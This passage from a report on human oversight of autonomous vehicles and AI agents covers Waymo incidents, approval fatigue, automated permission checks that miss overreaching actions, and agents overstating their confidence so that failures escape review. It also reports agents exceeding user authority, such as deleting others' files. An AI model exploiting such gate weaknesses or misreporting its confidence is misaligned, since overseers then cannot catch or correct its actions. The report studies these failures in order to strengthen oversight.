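A regional instruction removes a human check when the streets are least normal. The number of mistakes this causes depends on how often the check would have prevented one. If remote workers would have stopped one crossing in 10,000, letting 7,000 go ahead unchecked would probably cause no more than one mistake. If they would have stopped one in 100, it would cause about 70.

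Waymo could estimate this from its records, but no such figure is public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their remote staff step in. Waymo did tell Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. This suggests that many of the requests are unnecessary, but it gives no information about the ones the cars couldn't resolve.

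Human confirmation isn't fully reliable either. According to a federal investigation cited in the senator's report, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

Still, a car that keeps driving when it should stop can be far more dangerous than one that blocks a junction. In May 2026, a Waymo car carrying two passengers entered a closed highway lane in a construction zone, swerved through traffic cones and accelerated past workers. One passenger told the New York Times that he pressed the help button and that nobody answered until the car had left the highway.

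Waymo withdrew its cars from highways, changed the software and returned them in late July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

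These incidents show the limits of any system in which the car decides when to ask for help. Koopman told the New York Times that the cars often don't recognise that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. No published source connects the incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout.

### The Fourth of July and California's rules

Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and agreed to restrict where passengers could order cars. Even so, reports of stalled cars began more than two hours before the show. Some cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic.

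The mayor wrote that the manual overrides for public-safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The crowds were again a shared cause affecting many cars, but there is no public evidence that requests backed up that night. An alert for dark signals wouldn't have helped, because the signals weren't the problem. A more general alarm would trigger whenever a group of cars stopped near one another or sent similar requests, whatever the reason.

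California has tightened some rules since the blackout. Under regulations approved in April 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also electronically order driverless cars to keep out of an area. The 30-second rule limits how long dispatchers wait on hold, but it doesn't ensure that the car gets moved.

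The Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on emergency planning. San Francisco asked it to address the subject early, but Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's proceeding. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar matters, but not blackouts. The commission could vote on it as early as 8 October, and the wider proceeding remains open.

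A state bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for the local technicians who deal with stranded cars. It was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly in August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). According to CalMatters, companies would also have to keep data on their technicians' response times and on how they respond to fleet-wide emergencies.

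## How approvers' judgement changes under load

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests. People still answer but no longer look closely at what they are allowing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue a core vulnerability when the US government asked for comments on agents.

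Fatigue can easily make a queue look healthy, because a backlog that grows while approvers read carefully shrinks when they stop reading. If the three procurement managers drift from six minutes a review to one, they can answer 180 requests an hour instead of 30. The 27 requests that arrive each hour then take up only 15% of their time and almost never wait. Utilisation and waiting times look excellent, even though nobody compares the price of the pumps with the contract any more.

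The approval rate doesn't show how carefully someone is reviewing either. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful manager approves 97% and one who approves everything approves 100%. The useful figure is the share of bad requests a person refuses, but a company can calculate it only if it knows which requests were bad. Click records are a poor substitute. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, cautions that people may be thinking hard while doing little, or skimming while doing a lot.

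### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, it directly measured how often people approve a dangerous command. In auto mode, a second language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

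The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

It follows that the testers and the automated check both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Adding a tester behind the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, because testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

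Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers were already missing about 83% near the start. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the command, or not cared about files that weren't theirs. Anthropic also doesn't report how the vendor timed the swap. Someone who approves everything instantly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than a careful reader, so the late figure may partly reflect a larger share of careless testers rather than fatigue alone.

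The result also calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the study to explain why it was making that product's new mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who might lose a week's work would perhaps check more carefully. The study also gives no figure for harmless commands that the check blocked in the same sessions, and software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, these limitations probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

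### What people do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic, which takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. This is plausible, but the comparison with plans is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, while few have a strong preference about routine actions such as listing the files in a folder.

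Many users choose not to be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The approval rate doesn't include people who switch off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the command.

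Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

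This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grader was a model and could have made mistakes that favoured one mode. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had six seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though the amount of harm was the same.

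Approvers' decisions can shift over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code changes in public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%.

The agents' code may have improved, since their makers updated them during the period and the study did not measure quality. The evidence against this is that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and that approval of human-written changes fell over the same months. Part of the drift could still be reasonable, because a reviewer who has learned which kinds of change an agent gets right would also approve more and comment less.

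*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which used largely the same data, found no steady decline in any of four measures of how varied, specific and constructive reviewers' comments were. Vaguer comments may therefore not reliably show that a reviewer is tired. Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so even a real change in wording would have been a late warning.

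Developers who know about the risks of coding agents don't seem to approve actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading secret files, without a close look. Among the rest it was 67%, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. These results are self-reported and can't establish causation, but they give little reason to expect that emailing developers a warning would make them much more careful.

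*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports similar accounts of clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. It warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Software that sets future permissions from past clicks could give standing permission to actions that a tired user approved out of habit.

### A simulation in which asking more often is less safe

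If attention runs out, an extra request can do harm by using up attention that a later one needs. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe and 83 as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated gate sent every action above a chosen score to an approver. The approver's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests so far, $\ell$:

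$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the approver's capacity, the number of requests they can judge before they start to tire. With $C = 25$, the approver catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share they catch then falls to half by the fiftieth request and to one in five by the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
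|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions helps, even though some dangerous ones then never reach a person. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the approver's capacity is 25. If all 100 go to the approver, the approver misses about 4.4 of the ten by the formula. If a filter first allows the 50 that look safest, including one dangerous action by mistake, the approver sees the other nine while still fairly fresh and misses only 1.2, for a total of 2.2. Even if the filter allowed three dangerous actions, the company would still be slightly better off.

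Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. If reliability falls steeply enough with load, escalating everything is bound to be worse at some point, as Turan notes. The paper's agreement score of 0.52 doesn't come from people either, because language models played the three reviewers. The formula also has no term for rest, so it models an approver who stops work at 18:00 as just as tired the next morning.

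The most doubtful assumption may be that a fresh approver catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early on and 5% later. If an approver's catch rate falls from 17% to 5% after the first 50 requests, 8.9 of the ten dangerous actions get through when all 100 requests are escalated, and 8.5 get through with the filter. Reducing the number of requests barely helps if the approver misses most dangerous actions from the start. A company therefore needs to know how well its approvers judge when rested before it can tell whether workload is the main problem.

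### Skills that fade

A tired manager recovers with rest, but rest doesn't restore lost knowledge. A manager who hasn't personally bought a pump for two years may no longer know what one should cost. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents wear away the abilities that oversight depends on.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the machine's current state. The operator then has to step in for rare and difficult cases, which they are least prepared to handle. Agents add to the problem by producing more steps than anyone can follow, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and treat code that passes its tests as correct. Newcomers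 may never acquire the skill. Careless approvals can also influence the training of later models.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that learning to judge search results doesn't show that people will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan that keeps moving. Better explanations might help, but using one takes skill and attention, and a fluent one can increase misplaced trust. Better-behaved agents might make oversight unnecessary, but that depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and the law requires oversight now.

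The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but much less so about its size. It draws heavily on studies of other kinds of automation, people's descriptions of their own experience, and early results, such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows how fast a procurement manager's judgement declines, or whether approving an agent's orders harms it more than approving a junior colleague's would. The main remedy is easy enough to be worth trying anyway. Managers can place some orders themselves each month so that they keep dealing with suppliers and prices.

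### Fewer and larger decisions

An approver could decide on a whole plan, or on a finished batch of work, rather than on each step. A person can more easily judge whether a plan such as "replace the two worn pumps, budget €62,000" makes sense than whether to allow the eleventh of thirty database queries. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said that checking every step would make having an agent pointless.

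The study relates the best interval between checks to the agent's accuracy and to the time that people spend checking, finding the mistake and redoing the work. A simple version shows how these fit together. Let a check take $k$ minutes, let each step go wrong with probability $p$, and let each step take $s$ minutes to redo. If a mistake spoils half the steps between two checks on average, the total time is lowest with a check about every

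$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{p\,s}}$$

steps. With one-minute checks, one-minute steps and a 2% error rate, that is every ten steps. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is every 20. The formula assumes that the checker notices the mistake and that the agent can redo the work, so a payment or a deletion still needs its own approval beforehand.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily improve decisions on the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, people blocked 53.9%, even though seven of those ten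 were overreaches. Eighteen prompts is a light load, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. All three groups reported feeling in control. For a company, larger decisions need to settle whether an action is allowed, because a plan that ends with "ask before each purchase" leaves managers with the same prompts as before.

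### Load limits, breaks and rotation

A load limit caps how many requests one person judges in a session or a day. At 27 requests an hour, each of the three managers answers about 72 in an eight-hour day. With a limit of 50 each, they could answer 150 of the day's 216 requests. To answer them all, the company would need five managers, although four are enough to keep the queue short. The limit of 50 is only an example from a coding study with quick prompts, and nobody has measured the equivalent for purchase orders.

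The limit should count all of a person's approval decisions across every system. A manager who answers 50 purchase requests and then 40 expense claims has made 90 decisions, even if each system shows a modest load. When someone reaches the limit, further requests should go to another approver or follow the timeout default.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. Breaks suit the kind of decline that Anthropic saw within a session, but they are unlikely to cure drift that builds up over months. For that drift, Yu, Jia and their co-authors propose rotating reviewers so that no single person handles too many of the agents' changes, and taking a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. But a reviewer who rotates in, like a backup approver, may not know what the usual manager knows about a supplier.

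Targets can undo any of these measures. If the company rewards managers for the number of requests they close, managers with a limit of 50 still have a reason to rush through all 50.

### Planted errors

To check whether approvers are still reading, a company can plant faulty orders, like those in an absence drill, among the real ones and count how many the approvers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

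A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a manager refuses 16 of 20 planted orders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Running those 20 tests would take almost five months at one planted order a week. At two a day, it would take two weeks and add about 3% to a daily load of 72 requests. Anthropic's study planted one command per person, which gives a good average for a large group but couldn't show which testers were careless. The purchasing company could likewise pool its managers' results to see whether they catch fewer errors late in the day.

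Planted errors may also keep people alert. If one real order in 200 is bad, each manager sees one about every three days, so a day of careless approvals usually has no visible consequence. It would have one if two bad orders were planted each day.

Managers may learn to catch only the kind of error that is planted. If every planted order has an extra zero, they will look for extra zeros and ignore duplicate orders, so the planted errors should vary and resemble mistakes the agents have made. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company may later use the results to judge staff. A manager who expects that has good reason to refuse anything slightly unusual, which would delay good orders.

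### Showing what an action will do

Approvers sometimes approve requests carelessly because careful reading wouldn't have helped. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the approver can't see what the script does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command for clearing out old build files that deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a separate file determines what the command does.

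The Caper system runs each command in a sealed environment with no network access and records its effects before the agent sees any result. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted internet connections and any passwords read. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. In a test where seemingly ordinary tools secretly destroyed files, harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. On a broader set of tasks, the figures were 6.7% and at least 14.8%. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones.

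The approver in these tests was a language model, so the results don't show how much a tired person would gain. In the developers' survey, those who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and several other risky actions, which hints that people may gain too. But more information can also mean more to read. For the pumps, one line showing the last price paid would probably help an approver spot the extra zero more than a page of the agent's reasoning would. Caper's method also can't rehearse a payment or an email, whose effects lie outside the sealed environment.

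### An automated first check

Software doesn't tire, which makes it attractive as a first approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A language model judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

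In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

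Independent tests have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tasks with ambiguous limits to stress-test auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used those tasks to test three products. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 54%. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex were 80% and 93%. Stronger models didn't reliably help. One cut Claude Code's misses to a single case, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. It also blocked far more permitted actions.

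These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's study because the commands there were obviously dangerous. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a typical mistake was deleting a colleague's old files when the user had asked the agent to delete old files. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker can apply a rule it has never seen, but the user may well know the rule.

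When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could touch and in which part of the system, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a hurried user would leave gaps. Even so, writing down the limits seems a better use of someone's attention than reviewing one more prompt after dozens of others.

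### When the software gives up

Claude Code's auto mode still depends on a person. It returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. If it is running unattended, it ends the run instead. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

How often manual approval returns depends on the work. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks among Anthropic's staff, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions to build up, so a return to manual approval would usually mean that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the check blocked about 12% of permitted actions in a set of banking and messaging tasks. At that rate, twenty false blocks would take only about 170 actions, and people would soon learn to treat the return of the prompts as a nuisance.

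According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Many users will therefore see a run of manual prompts only after the check has blocked the agent several times. They will be less tired than someone who has clicked through fifty prompts, but they may not have followed the agent's work for hours, which is the problem Bainbridge described. They first need a list of what the check blocked and why. If they see only the next command, they may approve an action that the check has just blocked three times.

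## How an agent's confidence decides what people see

A gate based on confidence sends approvers the actions that the agent rates as likely to be wrong. It can catch mistakes that a price limit misses, such as the unneeded seals, but only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

An agent's confidence is usually a percentage that the model writes when prompted for one. A developer could instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or run every step several times and measure how often the answers agree. But Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial models don't expose those probabilities and that repeated runs are too slow and expensive for long tasks.

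### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the orders it rates at 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right orders from wrong ones. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose three agents each propose the same ten orders. Five are routine reorders, all correct, and five are unusual orders, of which only two are correct.

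| Agent | Confidence in each reorder | Confidence in each unusual order | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% | 40% | 0 | 0.86 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and results. To calculate it, sort the orders into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and give larger groups more weight:

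$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct in } g - \text{average confidence in } g\bigr|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of orders in group $g$ and $n$ is the total. Agent C has no gap on the reorders and a gap of 50 percentage points on the unusual orders. Each group contains half the orders, so the error is 0.25.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct order has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The ten orders make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect order. Agents B and C each give the correct order higher confidence in 15 pairs and equal confidence in six, so each scores (15 + 3) / 21, or 0.86.

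Agent A reports 70% confidence in every order, and 70% of its orders are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a manager choose which orders to check, because any threshold sends the manager either all ten or none. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any agent that always reports its average success rate. Agent C's percentages are badly wrong, but a manager who reviewed the five orders it rated lowest would find all three mistakes.

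The ECE depends on how the orders are grouped. If an agent gave the reorders 40% and the unusual orders 100%, its average confidence would be 70%. That matches its accuracy, so the ECE would be zero if all ten orders went into one group. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and width of the groups can change which of two methods looks better.

### Where to set the escalation threshold

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $r$ the cost of a review. Assume for now that review catches every mistake. An agent that acts alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, while a review always costs $r$. The agent should therefore act alone only when $(1-p)L < r$, which means

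$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if a review costs 1 and a mistake costs 4, a perfectly calibrated agent minimizes expected cost by escalating whenever its confidence is below 75%.

At a 75% threshold, Agent A sends all ten orders for review, at a cost of 10. Agent B sends only the five unusual ones, and the manager catches all three mistakes at a cost of 5. Agent C sends none, and its three mistakes cost 12.

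An agent that reports 77% confidence but is right only 22% of the time would also act without review. The average loss per action would be 0.78 × 4 = 3.12, compared with 1 for a review. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports both percentages as averages for Gemini 3 Pro on a set of coding tasks.

Mistakes often cost far more than four reviews. If a manager's time costs €60 an hour, a six-minute review costs €6. The threshold is then 99% for a mistake that would cost €600, and about 99.99% for a €62,000 order that the supplier won't take back. To confirm with 95% confidence that an agent meets the higher threshold, the company would need about 30,000 similar orders without a mistake. A fixed rule therefore works better for the most expensive actions, and confidence is more useful for cheap, frequent ones.

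An agent should ask for review less often on busy days, because the delay adds to the burden of each review. If a backlog doubles that burden from 1 to 2 while the harm from a mistake stays at 4, the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask falls from 75% to 50%.

### When the approver misses mistakes

Approvers miss some mistakes even when they are fresh. If an approver catches a share $h$ of them, a review saves $(1-p)hL$ on average, and it is worth having only if that exceeds $r$. The threshold becomes

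$$1 - \frac{r}{hL}$$

If a review still costs 1 and a mistake costs 4, the confidence threshold is 72% for an approver who catches 90% of mistakes, 50% for one who catches half, and zero for one who catches a quarter. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, a mistake would have to cost more than seven times as much as a review to justify asking about an action that was certain to be wrong. Blocking such an action outright or improving the reviews would make more sense.

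Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the agent and its reviewers as one system. If the agent finishes a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, and a share $a_h$ of the reviewed cases end up right, then

$$\text{reliability} = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be right, but did not measure this. Under that assumption, no confidence threshold for review could raise reliability above 90%, because the verdicts given without review were less reliable than that.

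GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the audits for review and Sonnet 5 29.6%. At 1,000 audits a day, GPT-5.4 would send people 96 more reviews a day than Sonnet 5.

The researchers chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin, so their actual target was 81%. By their formula, reviewers would have had to check nearly half of the audits to reach that target if they had picked them at random. Using confidence to pick audits therefore saved reviewers some work with both models, but about twice as much with Sonnet 5.

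Some systems also used only a few distinct confidence percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five across all its audits, which left few useful places to set a threshold. Moving the threshold past one of those values could send reviewers many extra cases at once.

### Too confident or not confident enough

Suppose the purchasing agents take 100 actions an hour. Sixty have a 95% chance of being right, 20 have an 80% chance, and 20 have a 50% chance. The threshold is 75%, a review costs 1, a mistake costs 4, and the managers catch every mistake they review.

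| Stated confidence | Requests an hour | Mistakes among those requests | Mistakes that go ahead | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 10 | 7 | 48 |
| 30 points too high | 0 | 0 | 17 | 68 |
| 10 points too low | 40 | 14 | 3 | 52 |
| 25 points too low | 100 | 17 | 0 | 100 |

When the agent is overconfident, the managers have nothing to review, and 17 mistakes an hour go ahead. When its confidence is only 10 points too low, requests double to 40 an hour, more than the three managers can answer. The cost of 52 excludes the resulting delay and is calculated as if someone eventually reviews every request.

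An underconfident agent also sends the managers more good orders for each bad one. Half the requests are mistakes when its confidence is accurate, but only 17% are when its confidence is 25 points too low. Managers who rarely find anything wrong may stop looking closely.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost because it has the same effect as changing the threshold. If an agent is 30 points overconfident, a 75% threshold works like a 45% one. A small bias can be harmless if few actions lie near the threshold. In the example, an agent that was four points too confident would send the same requests as an accurate one.

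A confidence threshold that suits one model can send reviewers too many items from another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared models that labelled text and gave each label a confidence score. GPT-4o's scores never exceeded 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person. Gemini Flash scored more than 91% of its labels at 0.7 or higher, and differences below 0.9 carried little information. Claude Opus's scores were more useful, since agreement was 54 points higher for its high-confidence labels than for its low-confidence ones.

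### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent did the work, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work started, at three points during it, and after it ended. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests.

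| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Most of the errors were overestimates, which reduce the number of cases sent to people for review. Across all the methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

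The estimates were also poor at picking out the failures. For all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it, even though the agent had less information then. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for discrimination was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution is falsely reassuring. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. The agent that reviewed the finished code thought it looked sensible and estimated an 82% chance, but the code failed.

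Confidence usually fell during a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. But it fell by similar amounts whether the task eventually succeeded or failed. If the agent had sent people a request whenever its confidence was below 50%, they would probably have received requests about only some tasks early on and about nearly all of them later, with little to show which ones needed help.

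Asking three models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### How readily different models ask for help

In some systems, the model decides whether to ask a person, and no software compares a confidence percentage with a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice. Each model predicted an outcome that was already on record, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, a lender approved a loan, readers found a comment toxic, or a viewer preferred one film to another. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person.

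The researchers gave the models hints of known accuracy, such as a rule that was right for 91% of loan applicants with high credit scores. They compared hints of different accuracy to estimate the point at which each model asked for help half the time.

That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so both tended to act on predictions barely better than a coin toss. It was 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it came out above 100%. Taken literally, that means those two would usually ask for help even with a prediction certain to be right.

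The models had no information about the cost of mistakes or reviews, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could receive far fewer requests without changing any of its rules.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while the models' real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. About two-thirds of the 304 combinations of model and situation showed overconfidence.

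GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company that used this confidence to choose cases for human review would send its loan officers too many and its moderators too few. These were single yes-or-no predictions, though, and agents may behave differently in long tasks.

### How tools change confidence

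In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that searching for information made an agent more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions and a code interpreter for maths problems. To compare the versions fairly, they looked only at questions that all three got wrong.

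On one set of general-knowledge questions, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 90% with search and 95% after training. On a set of competition maths problems, it fell from 97% without code to about 92% with code and 87% after training.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. An agent that looks up a pump online might become more confident in the price even if the page describes a different pump. Checking an order against the stock records is more like running code, and a clear conflict between the two might have lowered the agent's confidence in the seals.

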